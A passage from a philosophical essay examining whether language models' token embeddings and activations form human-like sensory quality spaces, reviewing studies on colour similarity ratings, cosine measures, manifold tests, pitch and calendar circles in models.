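An embedding has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so the embeddings cannot reproduce every value of M. They keep the patterns that many words share. Two words that occur with the same other words therefore end up close together, even if they seldom occur side by side. Suppose that "hot" has M values of 1.5 with "water", 1.5 with "weather", 1 with "soup" and 0 with "ice", and that "cold" has values of 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 1 with the same four words. The cosine between the two rows is 4.5 / 5.5, or 0.82. The rows differ only in their values for "soup" and "ice", and an embedding that compresses them will tend to keep the two words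 close.

Karkada and colleagues' main example is the months of the year. How often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so April and June occur together about as often as September and November. They prove that this regularity puts the months on a closed loop in calendar order, and they found the loop in embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia.

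They then erased the information about how often months occur with other months, and the loop remained. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So the place of "December" depends heavily on words that are not months. A structuralist who treats the months, or the colours, as a self-contained family would leave out much of what fixes their positions in the table.

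The same regularity raises the symmetry problem again for Clark and Lyre. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between months, moving every month one place round the loop would preserve all the similarities among them, so those similarities could not determine which month is January. The months' relations to "ski" and "beach" would distinguish January from July, but only if the structuralist counts those relations as part of what defines a month's representation.

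Real text is less regular than the theory assumes, and its irregularities come from how people write. The embedding for "May" is out of place among those for the months because the word is also a verb. The embeddings for years form a curve with kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them, even though the years themselves are evenly spaced.

Karkada and colleagues found similar loops and curves in a language model, Gemma 2 2B, but they looked at activations in its later layers. Their account is therefore proven only for the simpler models, though it probably also explains a language model's embedding table. They also note findings that models trained only on text arrange hues in a wheel, which they describe as "a form of perceptual grounding".

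### Colour and the physics of light

A defender of embeddings can point out that human colour space doesn't match the physics of light either, as Ekman's colour circle showed. Rosenthal mentions that a grey banana can look yellow, an effect called memory colour, and that surrounding colours can change a patch's apparent hue. If learning and context shape how things look, then similar sensory states need not come from similar stimuli, and the difference between the marks "hot" and "cold" is no objection to embeddings.

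The reply answers anyone who expects a quality space to copy the physical stimulus. It is less effective against Rosenthal's theory, because he ties the colour space to discrimination. "Hot" and "cold" have neighbouring embeddings, even though the lookup separates them as completely as it separates "hot" from "piano". Rosenthal can also choose stimuli for his just-noticeable-difference tests that avoid effects such as memory colour, but the effects of co-occurrence can't be removed from word embeddings in this way because the whole arrangement depends on them.

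Closeness in the embedding table does indicate that one token can substitute for another. If two embeddings are close, the next layer receives similar numbers and will usually process the tokens similarly. This resembles a measure of perceptual similarity that Quine proposed, on which one stimulus is more similar to a second than to a third if a response learned for the first carries over to the second but not to the third. Rosenthal rejects the measure because different responses would almost certainly carry over in different ways. His objection also applies to tokens, since "hot" and "cold" are nearly interchangeable before "water" but not after "the ice felt", and a single similarity score can't distinguish the two cases.

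Clark and Lyre can accept that embeddings reflect how words are used, provided that the resulting pattern matches a pattern of qualities. The embeddings of "hot" and "cold" are close together, which counts against a match with felt temperature, where the corresponding qualities should be far apart. An investigator might still find a direction in the embedding space along which "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" fall in the right order. But with hundreds of dimensions to choose from, this would be weak evidence of a match, because the investigator would have picked the direction to produce that order.

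### The choice of measure

Saying that two embeddings are close also assumes a way of measuring closeness. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), the red and orange of the opening example, whose cosine is 0.96. The distance between the two lists stays at 1.41. Adding the same list to every row of a table can therefore make unrelated words look like near-synonyms when measured by cosine, without changing the distances between them. Subtracting the average row before calculating cosines removes the effect.

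Stretching one dimension causes a different problem. The list (1, 1) is equally similar to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.71 for both. Tripling the first coordinate turns the three lists into (3, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosines become 0.95 and 0.32. The distances, which were both 1, become 1 and 3. Yet if the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by some weight, dividing that weight by three cancels the change. Two simple networks could then give the same output for every input even though their embeddings differ in which of two words is more similar to a third. The cancellation is harder to arrange in a real language model, where an embedding feeds many layers and most of them rescale their input first.

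Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this freedom can make cosines arbitrary. They studied linear models of the kind that recommend films. Each user and each item has a list of numbers, and the dot product of the two lists predicts the user's interest in the item. Training penalizes large numbers to stop the model from fitting its data too closely. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item tables, doubling a dimension for the users and halving it for the items changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty. In one version of the model, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself.

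If the penalty applies to each table separately, training has only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues compare this penalty to weight decay, which developers often use when they train deep networks, so the cosines in a language model may be less arbitrary than the worst case suggests. But the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, and the researchers leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of meaning. They proved their results only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

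Word embeddings have the same freedom when each word has one vector as a target word and another as a context word. An investigator can transform the first set of vectors by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the second set. The statistics of the text therefore fix the geometry only up to such a transformation. Karkada and colleagues get a definite geometry by assuming a particular kind of random starting point for training.

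Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should say which changes to a model's numbers they regard as mere changes of description. Rotating or uniformly enlarging the space preserves cosines, but stretching it unevenly does not. When a language model decides how much attention to give each earlier token, it multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. Stretching all the keys unevenly and shrinking the queries to match would change the cosines between keys but leave every output the same. Yao and colleagues point out, however, that this change does not affect the main stream of activations, which the embeddings enter, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there.

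They also consider the reply that training produces one actual set of numbers, whose geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but say that anyone making a more general claim has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. A theorist of sensory qualities must also ask whether an uneven stretch affects anything the model does. If it doesn't, a quality that changed with it would be like the paint on Paßler and Doerig's neurons.

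### A measure based on the model's predictions

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch have proposed a less arbitrary measure of similarity between tokens. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the problem this measure addresses. To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of a list of numbers representing the context with a list for each candidate token, and converts the results into probabilities. Transforming all the token lists by an invertible matrix, and the context lists by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every probability unchanged, so the model's predictions do not determine how similar two tokens are.

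Park and his co-authors use this freedom to choose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. For example, a word can be English or French regardless of whether it refers to a man or a woman. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent calculation called whitening, which rescales the token lists so that they vary equally in every direction. If someone shifted and stretched a whole vocabulary as in the examples above, subtracting the average would remove the added (3, 3), and whitening would remove the effect of tripling the first coordinate.

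However, whitening produces some of the structure that it seems to reveal. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, who argue that lists with many numbers tend to be nearly at right angles anyway and that whitening can make them so. If so, right angles between independent concepts are weak evidence that the model has separated those concepts. Whitening also gives a dimension in which tokens barely differ as much influence as one in which they differ greatly. Similarly, rescaling hue, saturation and brightness until colours varied equally in all three would lose information about how different the colours look. The measure also concerns the lists that a model uses to predict tokens. GPT-2 uses the same lists to represent input tokens, but many other models use separate ones.

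*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) defends the use of cosine. It uses independent component analysis to rotate and rescale the embeddings so that each axis has a recognisable meaning. The cosine is then a sum of similarities, one for each axis. For example, if the lists for red and orange are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, each axis contributes 0.48 to the cosine of 0.96. This makes a cosine easier to interpret, but only after the investigator has chosen the axes.

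How well cosine agrees with people's judgements also depends on how common the words are. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between activations from BERT, an early language model, were lower for frequent words than people's similarity judgements would predict. This held even after the researchers allowed for words with several meanings. If embedding tables have the same bias, the cosine between the common word "red" and the rare word "mauve" would partly reflect how often people write them.

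These points leave a structuralist without a default measure of similarity, though an embedding's similarities may still be meaningful. Researchers could derive a measure from the later layers if they found out which relations those layers use.

### Is the space smooth?

Colour space has three dimensions throughout its interior, with further shades on every side of each shade. Researchers often assume that token embeddings lie near a similarly regular surface, called a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* by counting how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. Doubling the distance multiplies the area by four on a flat sheet and the volume by eight in a solid, so the rate at which the count grows gives the number of dimensions. Around a point on a smooth manifold, this rate should stay the same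 as the distance increases, unless the surface bends sharply. Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis for any token where the rate changed significantly.

Robinson and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis for 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B. That is around one token in a thousand, and because the significance threshold was also one in a thousand, chance alone would produce about as many rejections without a correction for the number of tests. They also report p-values that take the number of tests into account. The lowest of these, between about 5 in a billion and 3 in ten million depending on the model, are much too small to be due to chance. The evidence that each embedding table has some irregular places is therefore stronger than the evidence about any particular token.

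The number of dimensions also varied widely within a model. At short distances, the estimates for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens ran from 20 to 531. Earlier work had found that most of the models contain some tokens that are isolated points, with zero dimensions around them. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word. Some of the clearest cases, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either a noun or a verb.

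The researchers acknowledge that a token that passes the test may still be irregular, and that one that fails may lie on a surface that bends more sharply than they estimated. A quality space also probably does not have to be a manifold. Rosenthal requires every point to have neighbours but does not require the same number of dimensions everywhere, and the number might well vary across the space of smells. The test also concerns a different kind of smoothness from Butlin and colleagues' indicator HOT-4, which is about responses to small changes in the stimulus. And a few dozen colour words could form a smooth surface even in a table where the token "affect" is irregular. The results are mainly evidence against treating distances across the whole table as distances in a single quality space.

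The table below applies the conditions from the preceding sections to the embedding lookup alone. The verdicts are inferences from theories that were not written with token embeddings in mind.

| Condition | Source of the condition | Result for token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli that an experimenter can bring closer by degrees | Rosenthal | Not met. Blending grades the embeddings, and no text produces a blend |
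| A limit to discrimination | Rosenthal | Not met at the lookup, where every token has its own row. The model's responses may have a limit |
| Inner states whose differences explain the system's responses | Rosenthal | Met. Later layers depend on which row the model looks up |
| A whole family of states with no interchangeable places | Clark, Lyre | Uncertain. Regular families such as the months come close to being symmetrical, and words outside the family help to fix their places |
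| A relation chosen independently of the match | Kleiner's version of Newman's problem | Met only if the investigator justifies a measure in advance. Cosine, distance and the causal inner product can disagree |
| Similar states carry similar contents | Paßler and Doerig | Met for the use of words. "Hot" and "cold" show that this can differ from similarity in how things feel |
| The system uses the similarities | Paßler and Doerig, Williams | Not met by the lookup, which retrieves one row without comparing it to others. Later layers may use them |
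| A smooth code for stimuli | Butlin and colleagues | Does not apply at the lookup, because tokens do not change by degrees |

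## Whether language models reproduce the human colour space

Looking up an embedding involves no comparison between tokens, but a language model can compare two colours when asked. To look for the human colour space, some researchers therefore ask a model to rate how alike colours are, as Ekman asked his 31 participants, while others measure distances between the activations that descriptions of colours produce. The ratings and activations may not match. A model might give human-like ratings based on what people have written about colour, even if its activations for colour words were arranged quite differently. Its activations might also form a neat colour circle that has no effect on its ratings.

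### Asking a model for ratings

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Ekman's 14 colours. They converted each wavelength to a hex code, the notation web pages use for colours (#FF0000 is pure red). In each prompt, they showed the model three pairs of colours with people's similarity ratings and asked it to rate another pair. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.84, and multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings produced the familiar colour wheel.

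Ekman's ratings have been in print since 1954, so they may have been in the models' training data. A model could also calculate an answer from the hex codes. To rule out such calculation, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with the nearest names from a website, such as "azure" and "vivid gamboge". The correlation fell only to 0.79, although two of the 14 colours now had the same name, "red". When they gave GPT-4 pictures of the colours, the correlation was 0.77, no better than with names. They also replaced each colour with words that 17 British participants associated with it, and the correlation was still 0.53. GPT-4 therefore doesn't need the codes to produce ratings that correlate with people's.

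### Matching two structures without labels

Correlating human and model tables of colour similarity assumes that red in one corresponds to red in the other. The correlation can be high even if the model's ratings among the reds are wrong, as long as it rates every red as far from every blue. Kawakita and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, cite a case in which the correlation was 0.95 but no individual items matched.

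Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is a stricter test. It removes the colour labels from both the human and the model distance tables, then tries to match the colours using only the distances within each table. Suppose that in one table, red and orange are 0.2 apart, orange and blue 0.7, and red and blue 0.9. In the other, the unlabelled items p and q are 0.3 apart, q and r 0.8, and p and r 1.0. If red is matched with p, orange with q and blue with r, each pair of distances differs by 0.1, and the squared differences add up to 0.03. If p and q are swapped, the total is 0.11. The first matching has the lowest total of the six possible ones, so the method selects it.

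There are more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours with 93 others, far too many to try. The method therefore lets the program divide a colour among several counterparts while it searches. It minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours i and j in the first table, D′ₖₗ is that of k and l in the second, Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i assigned to k, and the sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. The search can get stuck on a pairing that no small change improves, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest total. Only then did they restore the labels and count the colours whose largest share had gone to the same colour in the other table.

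The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness (the "colour-atypical" group). They rated pairs of the 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated all 4,278 pairs from hex codes, five times each, without any human ratings as examples. For comparison, the researchers calculated the distances between the colours in two standard colour models. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. LAB is the CIELAB space from which Brouwer and Heeger chose the colours for their brain scans. The table compares each set of dissimilarities with the average ratings of the colour-typical group.

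| | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | – | 1.08% |

For GPT-4, the method correctly matched 85 of the 93 colours using only the distances between them, which would have been impossible if human colour space were symmetrical. For GPT-3.5, it correctly matched only 11, but most of the wrong matches were to similar colours.

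Kawakita and colleagues conclude that neither model was simply calculating RGB or LAB distances. That seems right, but a model could calculate similarity from hex codes in many other ways, such as by comparing hue and lightness separately and giving hue more weight. The experiment with colour names makes such explanations less likely, though it measured only the correlation and used far fewer colours.

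The matching rate is also a poor measure of how badly a match has failed. LAB correlates with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, and better than GPT-3.5, yet it matches only 4 per cent of the colours, fewer than either model. This may be because a roughly correct structure can still fit best in the wrong orientation, which puts almost every colour in the wrong place. A high rate is strong evidence of a fine-grained match, but a low rate doesn't mean that the two structures have little in common.

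A low matching rate cannot show that a system lacks colour qualities either. The colour-atypical participants matched the typical ones for only 7 of the 93 colours, yet colour-blind people still see colours.

### What produced the match

The two OpenAI models, both from early 2023, were trained differently: GPT-3.5 on text alone, and GPT-4 on images as well. GPT-4's success therefore doesn't show that text alone can produce such a fine match to the human colour space. According to *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024), it is unclear which features of GPT-4 are responsible.

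Marjieh and colleagues have some indirect evidence that images were not the main cause of GPT-4's improvement. If they were, GPT-4 should have improved most on colour. But its correlation with people's ratings exceeded the average of the other models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, where pictures are little help. The researchers attribute the improvement to richer training on text. However, a general gain in correlation may not explain the jump from 11 matched colours to 85.

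Newer models have been given an easier test that uses pictures. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models three colour patches and asked whether the first differed more from the second or from the third. GPT-5.4 was right on 22 of 24 trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also leading models in April 2026, were right on 21 each. Guessing would average 12. The correct answers came from CIEDE2000, the formula that Kawakita and colleagues used to calculate LAB distances. Since LAB distances differ from human ratings, a model that judged exactly as people do might be marked wrong on some trials. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

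Yue and colleagues also found signs that some models rely on familiarity with the test material. In a separate task, the models estimated the colour temperature of the light falling on a standard photographers' chart. When random patches replaced the chart, GPT-5.4's average error rose from 715 to 1,417 kelvins. Claude Opus 4.7's average error fell from 978 to 752 kelvins, so the effect isn't general.

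Models match people less closely when naming colours than when rating their similarity. Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 and 103 English speakers sort 330 colours under 15 names. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with the English speakers at 0.59. The same speakers agreed with participants in an earlier laboratory study at about 0.73 to 0.75. GPT-4 used "turquoise" especially often, as its usual name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for the English speakers.

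Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the blues in roughly that way when the prompt was in Russian. But its naming got worse when the researchers specified the colours in LAB coordinates instead of hex codes, whereas its similarity ratings held up. The researchers suspect that it learned the names largely from web pages, where hex codes are common. A person can name a colour without knowing any notation for it, so this part of GPT-4's ability seems to depend on notation in a way that human colour naming does not.

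### The geometry of the activations

Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal states, because OpenAI had not made them available. Studies of activations use models whose parameters are public. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour terms with the colours' positions in LAB and found a significant correspondence, closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

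*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, October 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It covers five text-only models, listed in the table below, and PaliGemma 2, which also takes images. The researchers gave the models descriptions that people had written for particular colours. One dataset contains 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, most of them plain, such as "dark green". Another contains 21,364 descriptions in six languages, and these are more fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night". The researchers also used 122 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples.

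Most descriptions contain several tokens, so the researchers averaged the tokens' vectors at each layer. They calculated the cosine distance between every pair of descriptions and compared the results with LAB distances using centred kernel alignment. This method converts both sets of distances into tables of similarities, subtracts the averages, and takes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long list. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

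The scores were low, and for both sets of descriptions they fell by about 80 per cent between the best layer and the last. Because sample size affects the score, Loyola and colleagues also drew five samples of 122 English descriptions, to match the number of Munsell chips. The first three columns of figures below are averages over those samples. The last two come from a separate analysis that split the English descriptions by whether they contained one of the 11 basic colour words, such as "red" or "brown".

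| Model | Best alignment | Layer where it occurred | Alignment at the last layer | Best with a basic colour word | Best without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

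In the matched samples, alignment with LAB always peaked at layer 0 for Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Layer 0 is the embedding table, before any processing, so processing didn't improve the alignment in these three models. Gemma 2 2B peaked one layer later. Only Gemma 2 9B peaked further in, and its best layer varied a great deal between samples. For most of the models, these results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that alignment peaks in "intermediate layers".

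Some of the alignment at layer 0 may come from shared words rather than from colour information in the embeddings. "Dark green" and "light green" both contain "green", so averaging the token embeddings in each description produces similar vectors whatever the embedding of "green" contains. If the embeddings of "dark", "light", "green" and "red" had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the cosine between "dark green" and "light green" would still be 0.5, while that between "dark green" and "light red" would be 0. Descriptions that share a colour word also tend to refer to nearby colours, so these embeddings would show some alignment with LAB even though they contained no information about which colours are alike.

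The same effect could help explain why the descriptions with basic colour words scored three to four times higher than the rest, since thousands of descriptions that repeat the same 11 words would score higher. Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic words evoke standard categories, which line up with regions of colour space, and this may also be true. They checked that random representations score close to zero. A better control would give each token a random embedding and average the embeddings in each description, because that would preserve the shared words.

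It is also hard to tell whether the models lose colour information in their later layers. Loyola and colleagues found that alignment was low where a few directions accounted for most of the variation among the activations. Differences in colour might still be present there but too small to affect the cosines much. But the simple classifiers they trained on the activations became less accurate towards the last layer, which suggests that some of the information becomes harder to extract.

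A classifier for Mistral distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy at its best layer, layer 6. The study presents this as evidence that alignment with LAB predicts how useful a layer is, but Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0 in the matched samples. Of 120 correlations between measures of geometry and accuracy on colour tasks, only 15 were significant. A classifier can also separate warm from cool using a single direction, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the colours are otherwise arranged.

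Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception, partly because of how well the models' colour arrangements agreed across languages. At layer 0 this agreement was 0.56 to 0.71 on the same scale, far higher than the agreement with LAB. By the last layer it had fallen to 0.29–0.56.

Models that take images show a clearer colour circle. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the hue of a model's visual input and found that its representations formed a continuous loop. Hues that English speakers call green were bunched together, so the loop followed the names of colours as well as their appearance. Names may affect human colour discrimination too, since Russian speakers are quicker to tell two blues apart when one is *siniy* and the other *goluboy*.

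### LAB is not the human colour space

Together, these studies don't show that language models answer questions about colour as people do but have nothing like human colour space inside. The ratings came from GPT-4 and the activations from much smaller models, so the two findings haven't been shown in the same model. The studies also used different standards. Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, while Loyola and colleagues compared activations with LAB, which matched people poorly in Kawakita and colleagues' study.

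LAB gives each colour three coordinates, one for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The formula that turns these coordinates into distances is designed for small differences, such as those between two batches of paint. Even for small differences, researchers use different figures for what is just noticeable. Yue and colleagues mention about 1, and Loyola and colleagues about 2.3. People who rate the similarity of red and green are judging a much larger difference, which may not be predictable from small ones.

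LAB and human ratings correlate at 0.71, so a model's correlation with LAB only loosely constrains its correlation with human ratings. If a model's distances correlated with LAB at only 0.2, for example, their correlation with human ratings could mathematically be anything from −0.55 to 0.83. The extremes would require an odd coincidence, and human ratings would probably align with LAB much better than these activations do. The low scores are therefore some evidence against a close match with human colour space, but they cannot rule one out. The same caution applies to Brouwer and Heeger's 2009 finding about V4, which also relied on LAB.

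Human similarity judgements may not fit any map perfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions Amos Tversky's argument that such judgements break the rules of distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but in one of his examples, people judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. If colour judgements had such asymmetries, averaging the judgements for the two orders of each pair would hide them.

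The best remedy would be to compare a model's activations directly with people's ratings, without using LAB. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports such a comparison for images of 1,854 objects, using Gromov-Wasserstein alignment and 27 neural networks. Versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, performed best, matching about 20 per cent of the objects, where chance is about 0.05 per cent. Networks trained on images without labels or captions performed at chance. Objects are a harder test than colours because there are more of them and they differ in more ways, but the results show that researchers can apply the strict test to a network's internal states as well as to its answers.

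### Other senses

Colour is not the only sense for which GPT models can reproduce human ratings. Marjieh and colleagues also tested pitch, loudness, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. In the main experiment, the best model for each sense correlated with people's ratings as follows:

| Sense | Best model | Correlation with people |
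|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figures aren't directly comparable. Two halves of the human data for consonants agreed at only 0.63, so a score of 0.57 is nearly as high as could be expected. The loudness score is less impressive than it looks, because the eight tones ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and a model given those numbers could do well just by subtracting one from another.

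Pitch is a more interesting case because a model couldn't match human similarity ratings just by subtracting one pitch from another. Notes an octave apart, such as middle C and the next C up, sound especially alike, although many notes lie between them. The models' similarity ratings also rose at the octave, and multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings produced a spiral in which each note lies above the one an octave lower. The human ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. Shifting each tone by a tenth of a semitone, so that a memorised table of notes wouldn't help, didn't reduce the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones.

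However, music theory describes the octave in words and numbers. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it cited the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was twice the other. The explanations don't prove how the model reached its ratings, but they show that information about the octave was available to it. A person who has never heard of octaves can still hear that notes an octave apart are alike.

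Researchers have also asked models how strongly words are associated with each sense. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured properties such as emotional arousal, while others measured how much a person experiences what the word refers to, such as a flower, by smelling or through movements of the torso.

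For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six of these results on the sensory and movement scales came from GPT-4. When the researchers compared overall patterns of similarity among words, OpenAI's models did only slightly worse on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much worse on the movement scales. Google's models did much worse on both. The title's contrast between sensorimotor and other features therefore fits OpenAI's models better for movement than for the senses.

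Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, report that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, were closer to people on vision-related scales than text-only models were, especially in rating how easily a word calls up a mental picture. However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images, and Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour. Newer models are not always closer to people. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than the later GPT-4o, and that every model tested differed from people more than people differed from one another.

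Failure on these scales would matter less to a quality-space theorist than it may seem. The scales measure how much a word has to do with smell, and such ratings cannot supply the comparisons between smells that make up a quality space. For example, someone could know that flowers have a strong scent without knowing whether a rose smells more like a lily or a lemon.

Training can also quickly improve a model's match with human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, whose similarities among English words on the sensory and movement scales correlated with the human similarities at only 0.19. Further training on people's ratings of other words raised the correlation to 0.72. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words and also brought the model's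 movement ratings closer to people's. The model had learned something general about how people rate words, but it learned this from people's numerical ratings, without any sensory or motor experience.

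## Whether matching structure would make a content sensory

Suppose a language model were trained until its similarities among colours matched a typical person's down to the finest shade, and it used those similarities in its answers. That would be enough to make its colour contents sensory only if nothing non-sensory could have the same structure and use.

### Calendar circles

Days of the week and months have a structure, but nobody thinks they are sensory qualities. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped entries with similar directions and plotted what each group contributed to the activations. In both models, one group placed the days of the week in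 order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by giving them calendar sums such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 questions about days, covering seven days and seven intervals, and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing.

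They then changed the position of a day on the circle. If Monday is day 0, day number α belongs at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

which puts Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). While the model processed "Monday", the researchers moved its point to Thursday's place and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. A model that relies on the circle should now prefer "Saturday" to "Wednesday". In the early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about another day, especially in the weekday task.

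The position on the circle therefore affects the answer. But exploitation requires the model to use the relations between positions, and a later layer could treat Thursday's point as just a label. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the calendar circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the activation from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from months into addition produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month.

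The circle of days also lacks the gradations of a hue circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations steadily round the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Naming a time of day did not fill these gaps. It turned the activation for a day by at most 6.3 degrees towards its neighbour, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as far.

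The same experiments contain better counterexamples than the circle of days, since a structuralist can deny that the circle has the right structure or the right use. Llama-3.1-8B represents its running sum partly on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10. When Feucht and colleagues changed these positions to match a different sum, the model's answers moved towards the corresponding month, though the change had to be much larger than the natural values. Gupta and colleagues found that hours of the day vary along a direction almost at right angles to the circle of days. Pushing activations along that direction changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by one to two hours.

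Numbers and hours are not sensory qualities, yet the model orders them and its answers depend on their positions. This is evidence against the claim that any structure becomes sensory once a system uses it. Structuralists can avoid that claim by requiring the irregular, three-dimensional structure of human colour space, which neither numbers nor hours have. But the sense of temperature seems to have only one dimension, so a simple line must sometimes be enough, and the hours between breakfast and dinner also form a line.

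### A map of the night sky

Some non-sensory structures are irregular. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used the names of 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the models' activations.

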